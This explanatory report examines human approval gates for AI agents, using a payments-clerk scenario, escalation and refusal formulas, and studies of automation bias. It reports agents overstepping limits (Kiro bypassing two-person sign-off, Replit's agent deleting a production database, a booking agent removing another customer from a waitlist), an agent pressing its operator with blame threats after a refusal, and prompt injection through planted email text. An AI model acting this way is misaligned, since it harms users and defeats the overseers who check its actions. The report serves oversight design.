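# Human approval as a safeguard for AI agents, and how it holds up when the operator is deceived or pressed

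## How an AI agent hands a decision to a person

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone, such as searching company files, writing and running code, sending email and moving money. Some of these actions do damage when they go wrong, so many agents stop before a risky step and ask a person to allow or refuse it. Engineers call this an approval gate, or "human in the loop". The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to define checkpoints where a human must approve the agent's actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions by government AI agents. The safeguard depends on the judgement of the person who answers, and other people or the agent itself can mislead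 or pressure that person.

Definitions of an agent vary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines one as AI that takes in information about its surroundings, works out partly by itself what to do, and then pursues the goals its user has given it. How much harm an agent can do depends on two factors that IMDA distinguishes: the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and how freely it chooses among them. An agent that can only read the company accounts may need little supervision however freely it plans, but one that can make payments needs more.

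The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the model receives a view of the current situation and chooses an action, the harness executes that action through a tool, and the result goes back to the model for the next round. An approval gate sits between the model's request and the harness's execution of it.

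A manufacturer might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, compares them with purchase orders and prepares bank transfers. A clerk in the accounts department is its operator, the person who must approve, refuse or redirect what the agent proposes. On a Friday afternoon, someone writes under the name of a long-standing supplier to say that the supplier has changed banks, that an invoice for €48,000 is overdue, and that deliveries will stop unless the money reaches the new account today. The agent sends the clerk a request to approve an urgent payment to that account.

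### One escalation, step by step

The cycle begins when the model proposes an action by writing a request to use the payment tool, with an amount and an account number. No money has moved yet. The harness then checks the request against its rules. A matching rule triggers escalation, which means the agent pauses and hands the decision to the operator. A separate filter monitoring the agent can also trigger escalation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that sends the decision to a higher authority and lets execution resume only after that authority responds. Under this definition, the authority may also be another agent with more permissions or an automated workflow, but here it is always a person.

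The operator then sees the approval prompt, a message that shows the proposed action and asks for a yes or no. IMDA recommends keeping it short and clear, with the risk or a confidence score attached, because few people can decipher a long log. The clerk therefore sees a few lines about a supplier, a sum and a deadline. Such a prompt may misdescribe the proposed action.

The operator usually chooses to allow or deny the action, though some systems also let the operator edit the proposal. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations could require a written justification first. If nobody is reachable, IMDA advises refusing the action by default.

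The harness then acts on the reviewer's answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) includes sample code for this step. In that code, if the reviewer refuses a payment, the payment tool never runs and the model receives a one-line message that a human rejected the action. The agent then continues, and it can drop the payment, look for another way to finish the task, or ask again.

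Small choices in the code determine whether an agent has to ask for approval at all. In Roitman's example, the check runs only if the developer has marked the tool as needing approval and has also connected a function that asks someone. If the developer forgets the function, the marked tool runs without approval. An agent's permissions can also let it avoid the check. Wang and colleagues recount a 2025 case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the required two-person sign-off for production changes. A cloud service in mainland China went offline for roughly thirteen hours.

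### When the agent asks

Three triggers recur across the engineering literature: low confidence, an action that nobody can undo, and a cost above some limit. Roitman combines them into one rule:

**Escalate if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > B.**

Here p is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, τ (tau) is the lowest probability at which the agent may proceed alone, and B is the amount it may spend without asking. Any one of the conditions is enough for the agent to hand the decision to a person.

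IMDA lists payments among its irreversible actions, along with permanent deletion and sent messages. If a firm copies this list into the rule, the "or" means that every payment goes to the clerk for approval, including the €12 one, and the spending limit has no effect. To make the limit useful, the firm has to take small payments to known accounts off the irreversible list. IMDA also describes a looser rule that requires approval only for payments above a set amount.

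The Friday payment is odd because it goes to a new account, and none of the three conditions covers that. IMDA has a further category for such cases, atypical behaviour, and gives the example of an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also lets users set their own boundaries. A sensible firm would add "account number differs from the one on file" to the rule as a separate trigger.

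Where should τ sit? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it from two costs. Asking costs the operator's time, c. Acting wrongly costs w, which is larger, and acting correctly costs nothing. An agent that goes ahead with probability p of being right therefore expects to lose (1 − p) × w, and asking is the cheaper option whenever that exceeds c. Rearranged, the agent should ask when

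**p < 1 − c/w.**

If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the threshold is 75%. If the clerk's check costs €10 and a misdirected payment loses €48,000, the threshold is about 99.98%, so in practice the agent should always ask.

The derivation holds only if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. An agent with a 75% threshold that overestimates p by ten points will not ask until the true value falls below 65%, and overconfidence was the more common error among the eight models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined. The derivation also assumes that the right answer is whatever the human prefers, which matters more when the operator is under pressure. Under this assumption, asking always produces the right answer and takes only a little time, so the model cannot account for a clerk who approves a fraudulent transfer.

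It also matters whether ordinary code or the model does the checking. Code can read the amount and the account number from the payment request, but the confidence figure normally comes from the model. Roitman includes a template in which the rule to escalate at low confidence is just a line in the model's written instructions. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers fixed rules enforced outside the model. This seems right, because a cleverly worded invoice might change a model's estimate of its own reliability but can't raise a spending limit.

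Most systems handle most requests without asking the operator. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common design in which the harness first blocks any action on a deny list, then allows any action on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. Developers draw up the lists based on how reversible an action is and how much damage it would do. The purpose is to limit "approval fatigue", in which users click approve by reflex.

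An approval can also cover later actions. IMDA reports that CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system) can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy can still demand fresh approval when a later command looks suspicious. If the accounts department worked this way, a clerk who once clicked "always allow payments to this supplier" might never see Friday's request.

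### Approving an action, a plan or a finished result

Approving one action, as the clerk does in the supplier example, gives the operator the most detail about that step but very little about how steps combine. Suppose the agent first asks to update a supplier's record and an hour later asks to pay an invoice to the account on record. Both requests look routine. Roitman notes, in discussing how to test agents for security, that a sequence of actions can do harm even though each looks benign by itself.

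The operator can instead approve a plan. On Monday the agent lists the week's work, which is to pay sixty invoices and update three supplier records, and the clerk approves it all at once. In an example from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a plan exceeds a risk threshold, so a human approver receives a summary and the agent waits for an explicit accept or reject. IMDA thinks that editing a plan may be more productive than answering yes or no. A plan shows how the steps fit together and needs one decision instead of dozens. But the operator is approving steps that haven't happened yet. Friday's email had not arrived when the clerk approved the plan, and it is unclear whether "update supplier records" was meant to cover it.

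Review of finished work comes last in time. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the agent acts and then presents its results for inspection before it commits them or continues. This suits software well, because an agent can submit an entire change to a program as a pull request, a proposal that cannot reach users until a human maintainer accepts it. Payments have no equivalent stage, so a clerk who reviews Friday's transfers on Monday does so after the money has left. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that in July 2025 the founder of a company using the coding agent of Replit, a software firm, learned only afterwards that the agent had deleted his production database.

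According to Wang and colleagues, practitioners often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the result. They argue that users need controls in between. Two such controls are plan approval and a trigger rule that lets most steps through.

### What can go wrong on the human side

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to what psychologists call a commission error, in which a person acts on wrong machine advice despite contrary evidence. For example, a clerk approves an invoice because the agent labelled it "matched", although the purchase order on her desk shows a different sum. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as when the clerk overlooks a new account number because no warning appeared beside it.

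Complacency means paying less attention to a system because it has worked well so far. For example, a clerk stops opening the invoices after a year without a wrong payment. Official usage does not always distinguish complacency from automation bias. Computer Weekly quotes IMDA describing automation bias as too much trust in a system that has been reliable in the past, which is closer to complacency as defined here.

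Approval prompts lose their effect through habituation. People pay less attention to a message when they see it often and it is nearly always harmless. For example, a clerk who has clicked "allow" forty times since the morning might click it again before reading the prompt.

All of this can happen when both the office staff and the agent are honest. Social engineering requires someone who wants the wrong outcome and who deceives or presses a person into doing something harmful, without attacking the technology. A caller who claims to be the finance director and tells the clerk to release the payment is borrowing authority. The Friday deadline, if someone made it up to stop the clerk from checking, is false urgency. Coercion goes further and threatens the operator with harm, such as exposure or blame. A clerk who hears that she will answer personally for a halted production line is being coerced,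 even if the threat is polite.

### Three routes to the operator

An outsider can address the operator directly, a form of crime that is old and needs no AI. When it targets company payments, police and banks call it business email compromise. Attackers typically pose as executives or trusted vendors, according to the trade site Enterprise Security Tech. IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting centre, puts losses from it at $3 billion for 2025, second only to investment fraud. An agent adds what looks like independent confirmation. If a criminal emails a forged invoice to the agent and telephones the clerk, the agent's request seems to confirm the call, though the same person is behind both.

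The outsider can also work through the agent and never speak to the operator. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), gives the example of phishing emails with malicious prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the accounts department, the planted text would make the agent request the transfer and stress its urgency. The clerk might well distrust a stranger on the telephone, but she has used the agent every day for a year, and any complacency she has built up helps the attacker.

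In the remaining case, the pressure comes from the agent itself, with no outsider involved. The supplier really has changed banks, and the agent's task is to clear all overdue invoices by the end of the week. The clerk refuses to approve the payment until she can check. The harness passes her refusal back to the model, and the agent asks again, adding that production will stop and that the log will show who held up the payment. The agent adds these warnings because they might get the task done.

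Agents sometimes treat other people's interests as obstacles. In August, ASD (2026) highlighted a news report about an assistant that reserved gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. The agent made these changes in a booking system and did not pressure anyone. But an operator who refuses approval also blocks an agent from finishing its task, and a language model can easily produce arguments against the refusal.

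The three cases can look identical on the clerk's screen, with the same supplier, sum and deadline. One defence is a separate-channel check, which confirms a request by a route the requester does not control. If the clerk rings the supplier on the number already on file, she will expose the fraud whether the criminal approached her or the agent. If the agent itself is pressing her, the supplier will confirm that the new account is genuine, and she will still have to decide whether the payment needs to go out today.

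## Models of what a human check adds

A person who reviews an AI agent's actions can contribute knowledge of what the firm wanted, evidence the agent lacks, and the authority to take responsibility for the decision. Formal models deal mostly with the evidence. For example, a clerk who calls the supplier before approving a payment learns something the agent did not know. If she only rereads the prompt, she may learn nothing, and her approval then makes the payment no safer. The models are simple enough to work through by hand, and they show how a deadline or a long queue can make the check nearly worthless.

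### Wishes, evidence and responsibility

An agent's instructions leave things out. "Clear all overdue invoices by Friday" does not mention that the firm has deliberately stopped paying one supplier because of a dispute, which the clerk knows. Software has the same problem. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a model reviewing another model's code without a written specification can only compare the code with itself, not with what anyone intended. The person who asked for the program can compare it with what they intended, but a contractor who approves prompts for a department he has never visited probably doesn't know enough to do the same.

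The value of the evidence a human check adds can be measured. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a piece of information as the amount by which the best possible use of it reduces expected loss. A second source therefore adds the value of both sources together minus the value of the first alone. The paper applies this measure to what an AI adds to a doctor, but it works just as well for what a human adds to an AI. If the agent's files already contain everything the clerk knows about a payment, she adds zero, even if she would have judged the payment well on her own.

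The clerk's knowledge can also be worth more combined with the agent's than on its own. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples, a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's bedside impression nor the AI's search of old records justifies treatment, but the two together do. Similarly, an agent might notice a changed account number, which happens fairly often for honest reasons, and the clerk might remember that the supplier's bookkeeper never writes on Fridays. Together, these facts could be enough to stop the transfer.

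A human check can also make someone responsible for a decision without improving it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, would record who approved each action, so that anyone can trace even a reflexive approval to a named person. It does not address the quality of that person's judgement. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) applies a stricter test, under which oversight is effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, including the accountability of decisions. If a clerk's approval adds only her name, the firm has someone to blame. The prospect of blame may make her check more carefully, but a coercer can also use it to threaten her.

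### When both checkers make the same mistake

Suppose an automated filter misses 10% of harmful payments and the clerk, working alone, misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same payment only 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2). Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for mistakes that are related:

**P(both miss) = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))**

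Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors, which is zero when they are independent. At ρ = 0.5 the pair misses 8% of harmful payments, four times the rate for independent checkers. At about 0.67 it misses 10%, the same as the filter alone. The clerk still catches 80% of harmful payments, but the filter has already caught all of them.

Correlation like this arises easily when both checkers look at the same evidence. A forged invoice that matches the purchase order well enough to fool the filter will probably fool a clerk who compares the same two documents. Replacing the clerk with another model may be worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share substantially more errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)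 found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

People make somewhat different errors from models. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items. The error correlation was 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, but 0.41 between people and a model. Panels of three unaided people were slightly less accurate than Sonnet (62.5% against 65.3%), but on 12.7% of all items the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so people could have corrected many of its errors.

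Much of that advantage disappeared when people saw a model's suggestions. On items Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when Sonnet had offered candidate answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons, so the assistance may not have caused the whole drop. Approval prompts could have a similar effect, since they also present a model's suggestion, usually with reasons.

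Amin and colleagues describe a mechanism that could produce this, called correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's view as an independent second opinion although both views rest partly on the same facts. The clerk reads "urgent" in the supplier's email and again in the agent's request, and believes that two independent sources agree, when the agent got the word from the email. In their model, when the information overlaps moderately, a weak AI leaves the person worse off than no AI. When the overlap is high, giving the person the AI's advice never helps, however good the AI becomes.

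*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether prompts could make a model's mistakes differ from people's on prediction tasks. The prompts asked for contrarian reasoning or for attention to other information. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation between the model's mistakes and people's from positive to negative. Different evidence seems more likely to help than different instructions, and a telephone call to the number on file supplies it.

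### When the operator should refuse

Even with good evidence, the clerk has to decide how much suspicion is enough to withhold approval. Signal detection theory models this kind of choice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *The Effect of Decentralized Behavioral Decision Making on System-Level Risk* (Kaivanto, 2014) applies it to people who receive phishing emails.

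Let p be the base rate, the share of all proposals that are harmful. The operator sees some evidence, such as a new account number. Its likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of seeing that evidence if the request is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the request is harmless. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that this request is harmful:

**odds of harm = L × p/(1 − p)**

Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing is the better choice when the expected loss from approving is greater:

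**P(harmful) × cost of wrongly approving > P(harmless) × cost of wrongly refusing**

Dividing both sides by P(harmless) and by the cost of wrongly approving leaves the odds of harm on the left. Substituting the expression for those odds gives the rule:

**Refuse if L > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of wrongly refusing / cost of wrongly approving)**

Kaivanto's version also subtracts the costs of correct decisions, since reporting a real phishing email takes time too. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, instead calculate the expected value of every possible cut-off from the probabilities and payoffs of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and choose the cut-off with the highest value.

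If one request in 500 is harmful (p = 0.002) and wrongly approving costs a thousand times as much as wrongly refusing, the threshold is 499 × 1/1000, or about 0.5. For the Friday payment, those costs would be €48,000 and €48. Although harmful requests are rare, wrongly approving one costs so much that the clerk should refuse unless the evidence is at least twice as likely to come from a harmless request as from a harmful one.

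Then the email adds that deliveries will stop today. If the clerk believes it, refusing might seem to cost €960 instead of €48, and the threshold rises to about 10. Suppose that new account numbers appear in 90% of fraudulent requests and 15% of honest ones, which makes L equal to 6. She should then refuse the request if it has no deadline, but approve it if she believes the deadline. The chance of fraud is about 1.2% in both cases, so the expected loss from approving is roughly €570, which is far more than €48 but well under €960.

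The clerk reasoned sensibly, since paying could be right if the deadline were real. But the attacker set the loss she expects from refusing. Coercion also raises that expected loss, because a threat of personal blame makes refusing worse for her even if the firm would lose nothing.

She can correct for this in two ways. One is to treat the deadline as evidence too, since Kaivanto notes that scams invariably contrive reasons for immediate action. If deadlines were twenty times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, L would rise as much as the threshold and the deadline wouldn't help the scammer. The ratio is surely lower in an accounts department, because honest suppliers chase late payments too. The better correction is to ask what refusal would really cost. Usually it only means a delay while she makes a call, so the cost falls from €960 back towards €48.

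#### Haste also weakens the evidence

So far the deadline has changed only the threshold. It also leaves the clerk less time to look, so the evidence she gathers separates good requests from bad ones less well. Signal detection theory measures this with d′ ("d-prime"). Imagine that she gives every request a suspicion score. Then d′ is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. In Kaivanto's model, d′ is 3.0 for a user whom the deception does not fit and 0.5 for one whom it fits well. These are assumed values, but they show how the two effects combine. With bell-shaped scores of equal spread, the refusal rule gives the following results:

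| d′ | Threshold for L | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 96% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 10 | 77% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 95% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 10 | almost none | almost none |

When the evidence is poor, the clerk with a low threshold stays safe only by refusing nearly everything, which no office would put up with for long. If her threshold is high, she approves nearly everything, because almost nothing she sees is strong enough to reach 10. The calculation assumes that she knows how weak her evidence has become, but a hurried person may well not know this.

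Kaivanto also simulated an organisation of 100 people who each face one targeted phishing email a week for three weeks. When the simulated users followed the textbook rule, the organisation averaged 14.0 security breaches. The average rose to 19.7 when they weighed losses and probabilities with the distortions psychologists observe in experiments, and to 23.9 when each email also had a 5% chance of fitting its target well enough to cut d′ to 0.5. The worst run had 80 breaches, against 29 under the textbook rule. Kaivanto chose the settings partly to make the differences visible, so their direction is more informative than their size.

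For phishing, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) suggest in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* that correcting people's bias towards one answer (the threshold) brings more net benefit than improving their ability to tell messages apart (the evidence). In the accounts department, the firm might promise the clerk that nobody will blame her for a delayed payment before sending her on a course about forged invoices.

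### Attention as a budget

The refusal rule treats each request separately, as if earlier requests had no effect on the clerk. Suppose instead that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A filter escalates 500 of them to the clerk, including 18 of the harmful ones. She has time to review them properly, and her catch rate, the share of harmful proposals she refuses, is 80%. Two harmful actions never reach her and she approves an average of 3.6 of the other 18, so an average of 5.6 go through.

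A cautious manager might escalate all 10,000. Nothing would then bypass the clerk, but she would be tired and catch only 15% of harmful actions, so 17 would go through. Escalating everything would let fewer through only if she caught more than 72% while reviewing twenty times as many requests. All these rates are invented for illustration, and later sections give measured ones.

Deception undoes most of what the filter gained. If someone deceives the clerk so that she catches only 30% of the harmful requests among the 500, 14.6 harmful requests go through, nearly as many as when she was exhausted, even though the filter works as well as before. Blocking all 500 automatically would have let through only two harmful actions, but it would also have stopped 482 harmless ones. The clerk's job is to tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and deception makes her worse at it.

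The filter should also change how she judges each request, because the base rate among the 500 is 3.6% instead of 0.2%. If her own evidence is independent of the filter's, the refusal threshold at the original costs falls from about 0.5 to about 0.03. She should then approve only when she has strong evidence for the request, such as the supplier's confirmation by phone. She may not feel the need for such caution, since 96% of the prompts are still harmless and habituation inclines her to approve.

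*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats escalation as a decision about which uncertainties should get limited human attention. It cites a 2025 comparison in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more covert misbehaviour than blanket oversight at the same false-alarm rate, though this was a single comparison at one setting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that it can be present long before any visible failure.

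#### Turan's simulation

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this intuition into a curve. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or deploying a program. A filter gives each one a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those above a chosen threshold. The reviewer's reliability, r, depends on the number of requests already reviewed, ℓ:

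**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches its floor after 65 requests, where the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

Turan then varied the filter's threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the filter passed them or the reviewer approved them. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of actions worked best, but 42% of the dangerous actions still got through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. For a capacity of 50, escalating 72% worked best, and 22% got through, compared with 39% at full escalation. An attacker can therefore exploit the volume of requests itself.

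Turan acknowledges that the curve follows from an assumed pattern of fatigue and was not measured on real reviewers. The optimum also depends on the filter scoring actions better than chance. If its scores were random, escalating every action would be optimal under the formula, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions, so each extra request adds a small chance of a catch. Extra escalation does harm when it uses up a fresh reviewer's attention on actions that the filter could have recognised as safe.

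The data are also thin. All 125 actions come from one domain, and Turan labelled them alone and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labelled 83 of them (66%) as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. To estimate how far reviewers would agree about risk, Turan replaced human raters with three language-model personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The simulation is a good reason to test escalation rates on people, but not to adopt 64% as a setting.

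### Bainbridge and learning to defer

The worry that people are poor monitors of automation is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described chemical plants and aircraft in which designers automated whatever they could and left people the rest, including watching the automatic system and stepping in if it failed. Laboratory work on vigilance had already shown that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

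Her deeper objection is that engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If people's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, they have no clear basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The task is less hopeless for a payments clerk, who may know things the agent doesn't, but her objection applies to anyone who reviews long stretches of code that the agent writes better than they do.

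She also observed that an operator who has to act quickly can act only on minimum information, because a picture of the plant takes time to build up. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift for that reason. Someone who approves an agent's requests between other tasks has no such time to prepare, and a false deadline takes away the few minutes they have. The job also carries great responsibility but gives little chance to practise the skills it requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about overseeing today's agents and suggests that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

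Computer scientists study when a machine should hand a case to a person, in a field they call learning to defer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the field to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. In 2018 Madras and colleagues modelled the fallible person who takes over when the machine declines. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to hand over a case when the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right about it.

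This repairs a gap in the escalation threshold of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who assumed that asking always produces the right answer. Let h be the probability that the operator decides correctly. Asking now costs the operator's time, c, plus an expected loss of (1 − h) × w from the operator's own mistakes, where w is the cost of an error. The agent should ask when

**p < h − c/w**

where p is once more the agent's own chance of being right. In the earlier example, where an error is four times as bad as asking, an operator who is right 80% of the time lowers the threshold from 75% to 55%.

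Most work in the field treated h as fixed for a given kind of case. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets it vary with workload, and Turan credits the paper with the idea that the system itself can tire out the reviewer. The simulated expert's accuracy rises at first, peaks and then declines as the system sends more cases. A system trained to account for this was more accurate, for the same share of human work, than systems that assumed a constant expert. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and sends fewer cases when they were not, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the decline. It beat the standard method in tests with simulated experts on images, chest X-rays and hate speech.

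Neither group simulates anyone lying to the experts. Fatigue builds up over a shift and causes repeated mistakes that a system can learn from. A deceived clerk, however, may have an excellent record before her one bad approval, and the firm may not discover it until the real supplier asks where its money is. Until then, a system that relies on her record would keep sending her the requests she is least able to judge.

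## Laboratory studies of automation bias

Turan and Kaivanto had to assume how well people check when they are tired or deceived. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how people check machines, first with students and pilots in simulated cockpits and more recently with doctors who consult ChatGPT. Most of these experiments find automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), it is the only psychological bias named in the EU's AI Act.

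### The cockpit experiments

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each sat at a screen divided into quarters. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. In two others, they watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, the last quarter held an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

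The session had 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no instruction for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six, such as reporting a gauge in the red when it was not. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

Students missed an average of 0.18 of the six silent events without the aid and 2.44 with it. These misses are called omission errors. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the reading that contradicted the instruction was on the same screen. These are called commission errors, and 23% of the students made all six.

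Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for the unaided students. They gained about eleven correct responses on the events that the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the twelve that it got wrong. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. But this comparison weights all events equally.

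The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating it does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment, with 144 students, compared people working alone with people working in pairs, and the pairs did no better. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each kind. The partner also had arithmetic problems to solve. Colleagues who co-sign payments have other work to do too, so a second signature may likewise add less safety than it seems to. A lesson about automation bias reduced commission errors, but adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference.

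Professionals are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots experienced with computerised cockpits on flights with similar failures. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A clerk may likewise sincerely believe she checked an account number when she did not.

### Attention, trust and expectation

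The main explanation of these errors is that people have limited attention to divide between tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Someone with several tasks pays less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person learns that checking is unnecessary. Attention can also lapse while someone is looking in the right place, so a student might glance at a gauge with a normal reading and still press the button.

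Most of the cockpit results fit this account, since the joystick needed constant effort and the gauges only occasional glances. However, students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, and they found the work just as difficult. If the aid freed attention from the gauges, their tracking should have improved, so it is unclear where that attention went.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even in people who had only one task. The difficulty of verifying the machine's output mattered more than the number of tasks. For example, a clerk can compare two account numbers on one screen in seconds, but she is much more likely to accept the agent's account of a clause on page 40 of a contract without checking it.

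Reviews find that automation bias is common and has several causes. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) covered 74 studies and found that wrong advice from clinical decision aids raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Most of the research also found that people performed better overall with an aid, as they did in the cockpit. Romeo and Conti's review covers 35 experiments from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Over-trust explains only part of their results. In a dermatology study by Küper and colleagues, for example, trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI.

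Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide on teachers' contracts with the help of an algorithm's scores. Participants were more likely to act on a low score and end the contract when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a similar score had a Dutch-sounding one. They followed the algorithm more when its score fitted their prejudice. Similarly, a clerk who already thinks a supplier is disorganised may readily believe that it forgot to announce its new bank account.

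### Conditions that raise or lower the bias

Time pressure can make people rely more on a machine's suggestion. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, Cao and colleagues (2023) showed people a problem before the AI's answer, and separately limited the time they had before and after seeing the answer. People with less time afterwards stayed closer to the AI's answer, while those with more time beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effect depended on the task, and in spatial reasoning people resisted the AI even when hurried. This suggests that the clerk's decision depends on how long she can study the invoice before reading the agent's request, as well as how long she has afterwards. Any deadline shortens the time afterwards, even one invented by a fraudster.

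The evidence on workload is less clear. Sato and colleagues (2020) gave people a warning system that was right only 70% of the time. People who believed the stakes were high trusted it more, particularly when they were busy, regardless of its actual reliability. They still divided their attention well enough to monitor the system. Heavy workload may therefore make people more willing to accept a machine's output even when they continue to monitor it.

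#### Experience

Expertise offers only limited protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Bond and colleagues ran a similar test in which 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity, along with computer diagnoses that were sometimes wrong.

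| Readers | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Heart traces, not cardiology fellows | 86% | 27% |
| Heart traces, cardiology fellows | 85% | 42% |

Even the best group of radiologists got fewer than half the cases right when the machine's suggestions were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, the groups performed almost equally. This may worry an employer more, because ordinary work would not have revealed which radiologists could resist a bad suggestion.

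Knowledge of AI is another kind of expertise, and having a little may be worse than having none. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with minimal knowledge of AI tended to avoid its advice, while those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much. People with extensive knowledge struck the best balance between the two.

#### A good record

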